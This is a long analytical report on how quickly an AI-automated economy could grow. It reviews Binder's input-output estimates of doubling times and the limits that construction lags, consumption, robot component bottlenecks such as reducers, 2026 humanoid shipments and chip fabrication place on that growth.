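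Binder also runs a pessimistic case, in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. The extra computing is more than enough to account for the gap between computers' peak and actual speed, but not for the top of Carlsmith's range, about 100 PFLOP/s per brain. At that level, a server would replace only 1.3 workers, and the computers needed to replace each worker would cost more than four and a half years' pay.

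Suppose labour in the two-industry economy now costs 30 cents per dollar of output in both industries. The computers would add about $1.40 of capital per dollar of output, which is more than the machine industry's other capital. Growth would fall from 0.47 to 0.16 per year, and doubling would take more than four years. Robot bodies are unlikely to slow growth this much, but the first AI systems able to do the work might if they needed enough computing. Any such slowdown would shrink as the cost of running AI fell.

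### What the American tables give

Binder used the US tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries, and added one industry for robots and another for data centres. He took each industry's capital stock from official accounts that distinguish about 60 types of equipment and building. Private businesses also use public roads, water systems and power plants, so he added these, raising the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

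The growth rate depends heavily on how intensively existing equipment runs. Binder compares four levels of utilisation. The lowest is today's actual operation. The second, full production, uses all capacity during existing shifts. The third, emergency utilisation, runs plants around the clock as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. The highest is a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week with no stops. He expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two.

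| Utilisation | Growth per year with free labour | With robot and computing costs | With those costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At a growth rate of 0.56 per year, output doubles in 1.2 years, and at 0.79 it doubles in 10.5 months. Even in the slowest case in the table, it doubles in 2.1 years.

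Longer hours help so much because they reduce the capital needed per dollar of output. A building crew's cranes and excavators now work about 40 hours a week, so they would do more than four times as much work if they ran for all 168. Each building would still need the same materials. Binder assumes that a machine loses the same value each year however long it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall only slightly, by about 2.5 percentage points from 85% at emergency utilisation and by about 9 points from 138% at 168 hours.

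An economy growing this fast would have a very different mix of industries from today's.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

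The six existing industries in this table make up about a tenth of output today and would make up over 60% at maximum growth. That shift would take several years, so the growth rates apply to an economy that has already made it.

Construction, the largest of these industries, owns little capital for its size. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the government's capital figures, construction companies held $458 billion of fixed assets in 2022. That is about 1.4% of private non-residential capital, though the industry produces nearly 5% of output. Builders rely mainly on workers, and replacing workers is cheap in Binder's model. This partly explains why the calculated growth is so fast. It also makes the result sensitive to how well robots work on building sites, where today's machines do badly.

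Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data looked faulty. The other 16 average 0.54 per year and range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The figure for the United States is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables.

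So the result is not peculiar to American statistics. But Germany ranks last, behind Greece at 0.51, although it has one of the world's strongest machine-building industries. Differences in how countries value old factories probably explain part of this spread, and any single country's figure could easily be off by a fifth or more.

### What waiting for factories costs

So far, every new machine has started work the moment somebody made it. In reality there is a construction lag, the time between committing resources to new capital and its first output. A simple model shows the effect. Let capital K produce output at the rate aK per year, and let all of it become new capital after a delay of L years. The capital that starts work now comes from the output of L years ago:

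dK/dt = a · K(t − L)

If capital grows steadily, K is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this gives g · e^(gt) = a · e^(g(t − L)), and dividing both sides by e^(g(t − L)) leaves

g · e^(gL) = a

The economy grows by a factor of e^(gL) during the lag. With a = 0.8 and a half-year lag, g is 0.59, because 0.59 · e^(0.295) is about 0.79. The lag raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

| Construction lag | Growth per year if a = 0.8 | Growth per year if a = 1.6 |
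|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Construction lags reduce growth more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow-growing one. With a two-year lag, doubling the productivity of machines raises the growth rate by less than half. An economy that had already improved its machines a great deal would therefore gain more from building them faster than from improving them further.

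The average lag between spending on a factory and using it is shorter than the building time. If a factory takes a year to build and the owner spends at an even pace, the average lag is six months, because the first materials wait a year and the last hardly wait at all. For the headline figures, Binder assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. These lags correspond to building a factory in about a year, which companies already do. Most factories take one to two years, and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days.

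In the full model, the structure lag applies to only about half of all capital. At emergency utilisation and with no equipment lag, growth falls from 0.79 a year with no structure lag to 0.68 with a six-month lag and 0.49 with a two-year lag. An average lag of two years would mean every building took about four years to build, and output would still double in 17 months.

The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* gives each industry its own lag and adds delays for transporting and processing materials. The result is 0.68 per year, close to the 0.63 from the simpler version with two lags. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the detailed version assumes that AI eliminates all time spent on permits and that every project matches the fastest one on record. It also leaves out waiting lists, such as the multi-year queues for turbines and transformers. Leaving these out is reasonable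 for an economy already growing steadily, since turbine production would be growing along with other industries, but not for the first few years.

### What people would consume

Maximum growth requires people to consume nothing, which no society would accept. Binder estimates a more realistic rate with a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey introduced in 1928. A planner divides output between consumption now and investment that allows more consumption later. The best growth rate is

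g = (G − ρ) / η

where G is the rate with full reinvestment. The discount rate ρ measures how much less the planner values consumption for each year of delay. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a 10% increase in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. With a higher η it is worth less to the rich person, which weakens the case for making sacrifices now on behalf of a richer future.

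Binder's results correspond to ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5. At 168 hours a week, growth with full reinvestment is 0.95 after mining costs and lags, so growth with these values is (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.57. A discount rate (ρ) of 10% a year is high, but it may suit a period in which war or some other catastrophe could destroy the investment. The value of η matters more. In a survey of over 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. With η = 1, growth at 168 hours would be 0.85.

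The table below adds each cost in turn at the two utilisation levels that Binder considers most likely to bracket an automated economy.

| | Emergency utilisation | Doubling time | 168 hours a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| With robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| With mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
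| With construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| With consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Consumption is by far the largest deduction. In the last row, people consume 40% to 46% of what remains after the economy replaces worn-out capital. That share is much smaller than today's, but the amount consumed would double every one to two years. In his later essay, Binder gives a similar, rounded doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output.

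Consumption and lags together also slow growth by less than their separate effects would suggest, because a lag reduces growth by a smaller proportion in an economy that grows more slowly. In the simple model with a = 0.8 and a half-year lag, reinvesting only half of output cuts growth from 0.59 to 0.34, a fall of 43%, compared with 50% without the lag.

Competing firms and governments might reinvest more than Ramsey's planner would. Suppose two countries of equal size each have a maximum growth rate of 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces a little over twice as much as the second after two years.

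The 0.59 in the mining row is too high for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels and uses the solar, battery or nuclear technology Binder prices. He intends the row's doubled costs to cover both poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, but his separate calculation for a fully electrified economy gives only 0.45 to 0.50 at emergency utilisation, even before accounting for lags.

### How well the method holds up

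In 1945 Leontief used his tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder the forecast was within a couple of percentage points. This supports the idea that the inputs an industry needs per unit of output change slowly. But it doesn't show that they would change slowly in an economy that grew many times larger or in which machinery made up a sixth of output, because neither was true of the United States between 1945 and 1950.

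The tables record dollars, but growth depends on physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This matters little when every buyer pays the same price. If the price of steel doubled for all buyers, the steel industry's recorded output and every recorded purchase of steel would also double, so the calculated growth rate would not change. Errors arise when buyers pay different prices for the same thing. A smelter usually pays less per kilowatt-hour than a shop does, so each dollar it spends buys more electricity. An economy that moved from shops to smelters would therefore need more power plants than the dollar figures suggest.

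A single dollar entry can also cover very different products. A million dollars of machinery could be a row of ordinary lathes or part of a machine that only one company in the world knows how to make. The model lets the output of both double every year, but a sole supplier that can grow by only 20% a year would hold back all its customers until they found a substitute. This bottleneck is most likely in chips. Binder uses one figure for capital per dollar of output for each of about 70 broad industry groups, so a chip factory gets the same capital requirement as a plant that assembles measuring instruments.

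Averaging across industries can also make growth look too slow. When Binder replaced a table of 398 industries with one of 45, the calculated American growth rate fell by about 11%, apparently because the coarser table mixes industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. More detailed tables would probably raise the calculated rate further, though they would also show more products that are hard to scale up.

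The capital figures make growth look faster than it would be, because the government reports capital net of depreciation. A ten-year-old press counts for only a fraction of its original price even if it still stamps as many parts as when it was new, but a growing economy has to pay full price for each new press. In the two-industry example, suppose the machines valued at $175 would cost $233 new. The same $82.50 of extra machines would then expand the stock by 35% a year instead of 47%, and doubling would take about two years.

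Lower replacement costs would offset some of this. Binder notes that much of the recorded depreciation is obsolescence, where a machine loses value because a better one exists. With technology fixed, nobody would need to replace machines for that reason. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation has the same weakness if their $5.4 trillion is also a net figure, like the official capital series.

The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weak evidence, because they share an origin. Davidson and Hadshar credit their comparison of value added and capital to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work Binder's series builds on. Both calculations also use the same government accounts. The payback time of a humanoid is a more independent check, but its authors trust it less. A reader who commented on the third part of *The AI industrial explosion* had estimated how long a machine shop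 staffed by people would take to copy itself. He also arrived at about a year, though he called his analysis much cruder than Binder's.

Other simplifications make the growth estimates too low. Binder assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers and their wages. Cheaper or simpler designs could speed up growth considerably.

All of this concerns how fast an automated economy could grow, not whether one will exist. Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder concedes part of this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen, which he says may be right but is a claim about technology, not economics. His argument goes too far, because a fully automated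 economy could also grow slowly if one essential supplier could not expand, or if the economy's owners chose to consume nearly all of its output.

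## How quickly today's industry could start to build itself

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy already mostly devoted to machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy mostly serves consumers. Shifting it toward those industries would take years, and people would do much of the early work.

### People directed by AI

An AI that can plan factory work may arrive well before there are enough robots to carry it out. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to fill the gap with AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and the AI would watch and advise them as they worked. A novice electrician, for example, could wire a switchboard with expert guidance. The AI would also search the recordings for faster ways to run the plant, and on a large building project it could change the plan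 whenever a crew fell behind.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough factors to estimate the gain in physical output.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 |
| More manual workers | 2 |
| Total | about 10 |

The factor for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produces about 20% more than the average worker. A worker three standard deviations above, roughly the best in 700, would produce 60% more, and a similar study implies 90%. So for a factor of 2, AI advice would have to make an ordinary worker slightly better than almost anyone doing the job today. Advice can help when a worker doesn't know what to do next, but much of the difference between people comes from practice, strength and quick hands.

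For firms, the cited research implies that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. The estimate uses two standard deviations here instead of three because AI can't quickly give a firm better equipment. But the measured gap between firms already includes differences in equipment. It also includes differences in staff, so the estimate probably counts some of the gain from better workers twice.

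The factor for extra manual workers is not based on a study. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that people whose office jobs AI has taken over would move to physical work, and that this "could easily be another 2X". But those people would need tools and machines. In the formula Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), with α at one third and capital fixed, doubling both the number of workers and their productivity raises output only 2.5 times. Better-run firms would bring the total to about 7.6. With the low ends of the ranges, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, the total is 3.5. Running existing machines at night could make up some of the shortfall, but a tenfold gain looks optimistic.

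The gain would come only once, whatever its size, because people can work only so efficiently. But it could come quickly, since it needs phones and software instead of new factories. The same workers could also build the first robot plants. Binder expects investors in this period to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might well employ more people than before.

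### How fast robot output could rise

In an April 2026 study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast manufacturers could increase the supply of robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited. Ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything in their scenario.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
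|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoid robots that year. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative, because doubling is easy when an industry starts from a few hundred units and sells mainly to researchers and marketing departments. They trust the figure for four-legged robots more. Those robots already do inspection and security work, and Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does.

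They looked at wars to see what a sudden rise in demand can do. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after each shock, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
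| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which exclude synthetic rubber and drones. Even with huge government funding, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

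The output of robot arms, for example, currently grows by about 9% a year, a yearly factor of 1.09, and so doubles every eight years. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 1.5 to 2.4, and output would then double every 10 to 20 months. For mature types of robot as a group, Denain and Rivière give a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

They then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would take output to between 10 and 30 million a year. Six products from two wars are thin evidence for that estimate. Wartime production also had an advantage, because a government at war can order a car company to make tanks. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to their buyers than tanks were.

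Growth rates from other industries also can't show what would run short, so Denain and Rivière looked at factories and parts separately.

### Factories and the people in them

How soon a robot plant can open usually depends more on installing and testing the production line than on constructing the building. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more common there. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States.

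The floor-space estimate starts with RoboFab, the American factory where Agility Robotics makes its Digit robots. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year, but the estimate uses only 60% of that target as a precaution. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Car factories have a similar output per square foot, which makes the figure plausible, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

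Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be far too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants would need fewer people per robot, though probably not as few as a sixth. Even 800,000 is a tiny part of the world's manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to hold back robot production.

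### The parts that would run out first

Most robot parts are plentiful, but reducers are much scarcer. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras.

A reducer is a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. It converts an electric motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a robot's knee needs to lift a heavy leg. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 60 times a minute, with nearly 50 times the turning force. The gears must fit together very closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack in a shoulder can let a hand 70 centimetres away move by more than a millimetre.

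A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, which come in three main types. Planetary reducers suit the thighs because several small gears roll around a central one and share the load. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave gears use a thin, flexible toothed ring and fit into tight spaces such as wrists.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year |
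|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Current supply would therefore allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. The real limit is lower, because this calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, and makers of industrial arms need them too. Better hands would also need more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised units in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

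If reducers stopped being scarce, other parts would run short at a slightly higher level of production. Today's supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for 1.5 million.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans. They find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand suddenly rises, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

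Their final estimate combines these limits. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030. They conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

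The range doesn't account for robots helping to build robots. Denain and Rivière think this would speed up production only after the first few waves, when enough capable robots were at work. The omission probably matters little over three years, but it makes their method unsuitable for the decade after that.

### Production in 2026

Output of humanoid robots has kept growing at roughly its earlier rate, though nobody has an exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 robots shipped worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

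Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The third-quarter rate is equivalent to about 64,000 a year. If output doubled every nine months, it would reach about 200,000 a year around the end of 2027, which is where Denain and Rivière start their scenario.

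Official Chinese expectations are much higher. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. To reach that total by Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship about 62,000 in the last quarter, almost four times as many as in the third. The official forecast may include cheap consumer models that Counterpoint leaves out. PrimeBOT, whose robots start at about $3,000, says it made its second 5,000 in two weeks. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 in total by September.

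Most of the new robots greet visitors, guide tourists or work in shops rather than make things. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. In August, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) was more optimistic about factories, but Counterpoint's Ethan Qi still places manufacturing and warehouse work at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. The chief sign of industrial demand is that UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the Walker S series, its factory model, to 5,000. The rise in output therefore shows that companies can make humanoids in quantity, but it isn't yet the response to useful manual labour that Denain and Rivière have in mind.

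Tesla has begun making Optimus robots on a production line in Fremont, California, in space where it used to assemble two car models. *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026), an account of the company's third-quarter report in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión, gives Musk's target as 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, or twice as many as the world's current supply of reducers would allow, based on Denain and Rivière's parts list. Musk warned that growth would be slow and that reliability was still a central obstacle. The robots Tesla makes this year will stay inside the company for testing and data collection.

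### A small automated sector inside a large economy

Even ten million robots a year would not double an economy by themselves, because they would need factories, materials and power to work with. Binder first treats this as a problem of seed money. Investors use part of the existing economy's output to build an automated sector, which starts from nothing and reinvests everything it makes. If K is the sector's capital, g its growth rate, Y the output of the existing economy and s the share that investors divert each year, then

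dK/dt = gK + sY

If Y stays constant, the solution is

K = (sY/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output requires k units of capital, the sector must reach K = kY. Substituting this and solving for the time gives

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

The table uses k = 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to yearly output.

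| Share of output diverted | Years to double if g = 0.6 | Years to double if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Cutting the investment from 13% of output to 0.1%, a factor of 130, only roughly triples the time to double. Because growth compounds, the automated sector's growth rate matters much more than the amount it starts with. A country that held automated industry to a thousandth of its economy would delay the doubling by about eight years at g = 0.6, provided that the sector could keep reinvesting.

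The United States now spends about 13% of its output on buildings, equipment and housing, so Binder treats that share as a rough upper limit. This limit is generous because most of the money replaces things that have worn out. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would shrink, but the formula assumes it stays constant. With 3% diverted, the formula gives about seven years at g = 0.6.

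The formula also assumes the automated sector can buy whatever it needs from the start. But investors could not spend 13% of American output on machine tools, because all machinery makes up only 1.1% of output.

### Which industries would grow first

Binder's fuller model deals with this shortage by treating 71 American industries separately, since the 398-industry tables made the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Output that isn't needed for current production, replacing worn-out capital or consumption is available for new capital. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

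Whether the planner aimed for electricity, robots or shoes would make little difference over a long enough period. In the model, the planner first moves the economy towards the mix of industries that grows fastest. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway, because on a long journey it is faster to drive to the motorway first, even if it is slightly out of the way, and leave it only near the destination.

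Binder uses electricity and other utilities as his measure of the economy's size, since almost every industry needs energy.

| | Years to first doubling | Further years to second | Further years to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| With robot and computing costs, today's hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| With those costs, running around the clock | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

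The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, and by the third the economy is growing almost as fast as it can. Paying for robots and computers adds just a few months. Running existing plants day and night saves nearly two years on the first doubling, because it gives the planner more output before building anything new.

Machinery and metals double within months. Both industries are small today, and much of their output goes to replacing equipment and supplying consumer industries, so the planner can quickly redirect it to new machine shops and smelters. Construction grows somewhat more slowly, and utilities grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth.

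Suppose, using invented numbers, that machinery makes up 1% of output and needs $1 of capital for each dollar it produces in a year. Doubling it takes new capital worth 1% of the economy's yearly output. If utilities make up 2% of output and need $4 of capital per dollar, doubling them takes 8%. The planner therefore gains more by first building machines, which can then help make the turbines and power lines. Utilities also have less output to redirect, because homes and businesses already use most of it.

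The fast results require heavy investment. If consumption stays at today's level in the round-the-clock case, investment's share of output passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would keep consumption flat for that long.

### Adding construction time and consumption

The start is slower under more realistic assumptions, because new factories and power plants take time to build and people would want some of the extra output for themselves. Binder combines a construction lag with a cap on the share of output the economy invests, and never lets consumption fall below today's level. The table gives the number of years until utilities first double, assuming that plants run around the clock.

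| Maximum share invested | No lag | Average lag of six months | Average lag of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | about 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output invested and a six-month lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years, so utilities quadruple in 6.6 years. Investing more than about 70% of output brings almost no benefit, because machine makers and builders can't expand any faster.

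Construction time delays growth more at this stage than it would later. A six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, because the planner has to wait for the machine shops, then for the plants those shops supply, and then for the power stations. The average lag is therefore one of the most important assumptions in the model. Six months is about right if companies build large plants in a year, but power stations and grid connections often take much longer now.

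Operating hours matter nearly as much. If plants kept today's hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without a lag, and probably about six years with a six-month lag. An automated economy would have good reason to run its plants at night, but people would still operate most of them during the first year or two, and finding enough staff for night shifts would be difficult.

Binder also starts counting from the point when AI can already do every job at the assumed cost, and he assumes that investors act at once. Automated builders might at first be slow and make expensive mistakes, which would add time. But the start would be quicker if companies had expanded machinery and chip production before AGI arrived. He doesn't estimate either effect.

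### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure. An economy growing at full speed would have little use for many of the shops and offices, so it could take them apart and reuse the pieces. Binder tested this by letting the planner demolish capital in any industry and recover part of its value as construction work, machinery or electronics.

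Even when the planner recovered an unrealistically high share, utilities doubled only a few months sooner. Most existing capital serves consumers, so tearing it down would lower living standards, which the model does not allow. The largest surplus is in housing, but houses contain very little that a steelworks could use. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods also makes almost no difference, because they account for less than 2% of consumption.

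In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful about existing capital. They expect companies to convert present plants to robot production, as Tesla has done on a small scale with its car lines, and they think better robots will have made new factories cheaper to build by the time the world needs them. Both views can be right because they concern different quantities. Converting a few dozen car plants could raise robot output enormously from its present level, but robots would be only a small part of a growing economy, and converted car plants don't generate electricity.

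### How many robots the two studies expect

In Binder's round-the-clock case, the United States has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. If they worked as fast as people, 20 million robots running day and night would do as much work as nearly 90 million workers. He compares this with Denain and Rivière's estimates and concludes that his early figures are at least not absurd.

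Binder counts all the robots in use, while Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production, so comparing their figures takes some care. If humanoid output rises steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030, companies will have made between 7 and 8 million by then. If output doubled again during 2031, the total would pass 20 million at the end of that year, which matches Binder's figure. If output reached only 5 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled, the total would be about 12 million, and if it reached 3 million, the total would be about 7 million. Binder's figure thus corresponds to the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible and is about three times what they consider clearly achievable.

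The figure also covers only the United States, while theirs covers the world. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of all humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A model of China would start with more of the right suppliers and faster construction. The American model holds net exports fixed, so nearly everything has to be built at home, whereas a real country trying to build quickly would import machine tools and robots for as long as others would sell them.

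After the fourth year the two methods give very different results. Denain and Rivière assume that people stay in charge of every factory, which is reasonable for the first few years but too cautious later. Binder assumes that robots do all the work from the first day. His tables also treat all machinery as a single category, so they leave out the time a gear maker would need to order grinding machines and learn to hold the tolerances. If that took two years, robot production would reach Binder's figures up to two years later than he projects, but the later doublings need not take any longer once the reducers were available.

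## How chips are made and which steps still need people

A new robot factory in China can open within a year, but a chip fab usually takes about two years to build, and its first wafers then take months to process. People build the fab, install and repair its machines, and find out why chips fail, but they rarely touch the wafers. Their work is much harder to automate than moving wafers.

### From silicon wafer to server

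An AI chip starts on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across and less than a millimetre thick. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, and the machines make all of them together, one patterned layer at a time.

For each layer, a deposition machine first covers the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. Another machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern from a mask onto the photoresist. A chemical washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. In some layers, machines also add impurities such as boron or phosphorus so that the exposed regions can work as transistors (Cafiero, *Chip fabrication*, 2025). The first layers form the transistors, and later ones form the metal wiring that connects them.

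Even the simplest chipmaking process, with five masks, takes about 100 steps, according to Kiel University's *Process Integration*. STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor value chain* gives more than 300 steps for a chip, and a Samsung executive has spoken of thousands. The counts differ partly because advanced chips have more layers and partly because companies define a step differently.

A common industry rule of thumb is that a wafer spends 1 to 1.5 days in the fab for each mask layer, so a chip with 80 mask layers would take about 11 to 17 weeks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association that roughly fit this estimate: 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

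Probes then test each chip electrically, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips with vertical copper connections running through them. In advanced packaging, machines mount the processor and several of these stacks close together on a base with very fine wiring, so data can move between them quickly. After more tests, the package goes onto a circuit board and into a server.

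Tests between these stages matter because one bad part can ruin all the others. If each of the 12 chips in a memory stack has a 99% chance of being sound and well connected, 89% of the stacks work. If a package used eight untested stacks, all eight would work only 38% of the time. Assembly now rivals the wafer fab as a critical control point, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI-Driven Collaboration*. ECIA, the American trade body for electronic components, says final assembly and testing can add 4 to 8 weeks, so an advanced processor takes roughly 18 to 28 weeks from blank wafer to finished package.

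### What a modern fab does automatically

In a modern fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers in sealed boxes between machines, where small robot arms take the wafers out. Fabs keep people away partly because people shed skin and fibres that can ruin a chip. STMicroelectronics describes its cleanrooms as 1,000 times cleaner than a hospital operating room.

Software tracks every box of wafers and chooses which one a free machine should process next, a decision called dispatching. Fabs have traditionally used fixed rules for this. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to do it instead. Whenever a machine becomes free, the network scores the waiting batches, sometimes thousands of them, and picks one. During training, it received immediate rewards for avoiding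 long processing and idle times, and delayed rewards when the whole fab processed more wafers and used its equipment better. A separate filter blocks choices that break technical rules, such as choices that would let wafers corrode. Throughput and equipment use rose consistently, though only in detailed simulations of real fabs.

Other machines measure the wafers between steps, and software uses the results to correct the settings. Boyd Finlay of the software company Tignis told Semiconductor Engineering that advanced lithography involves well over 1,000 equipment and process parameters.

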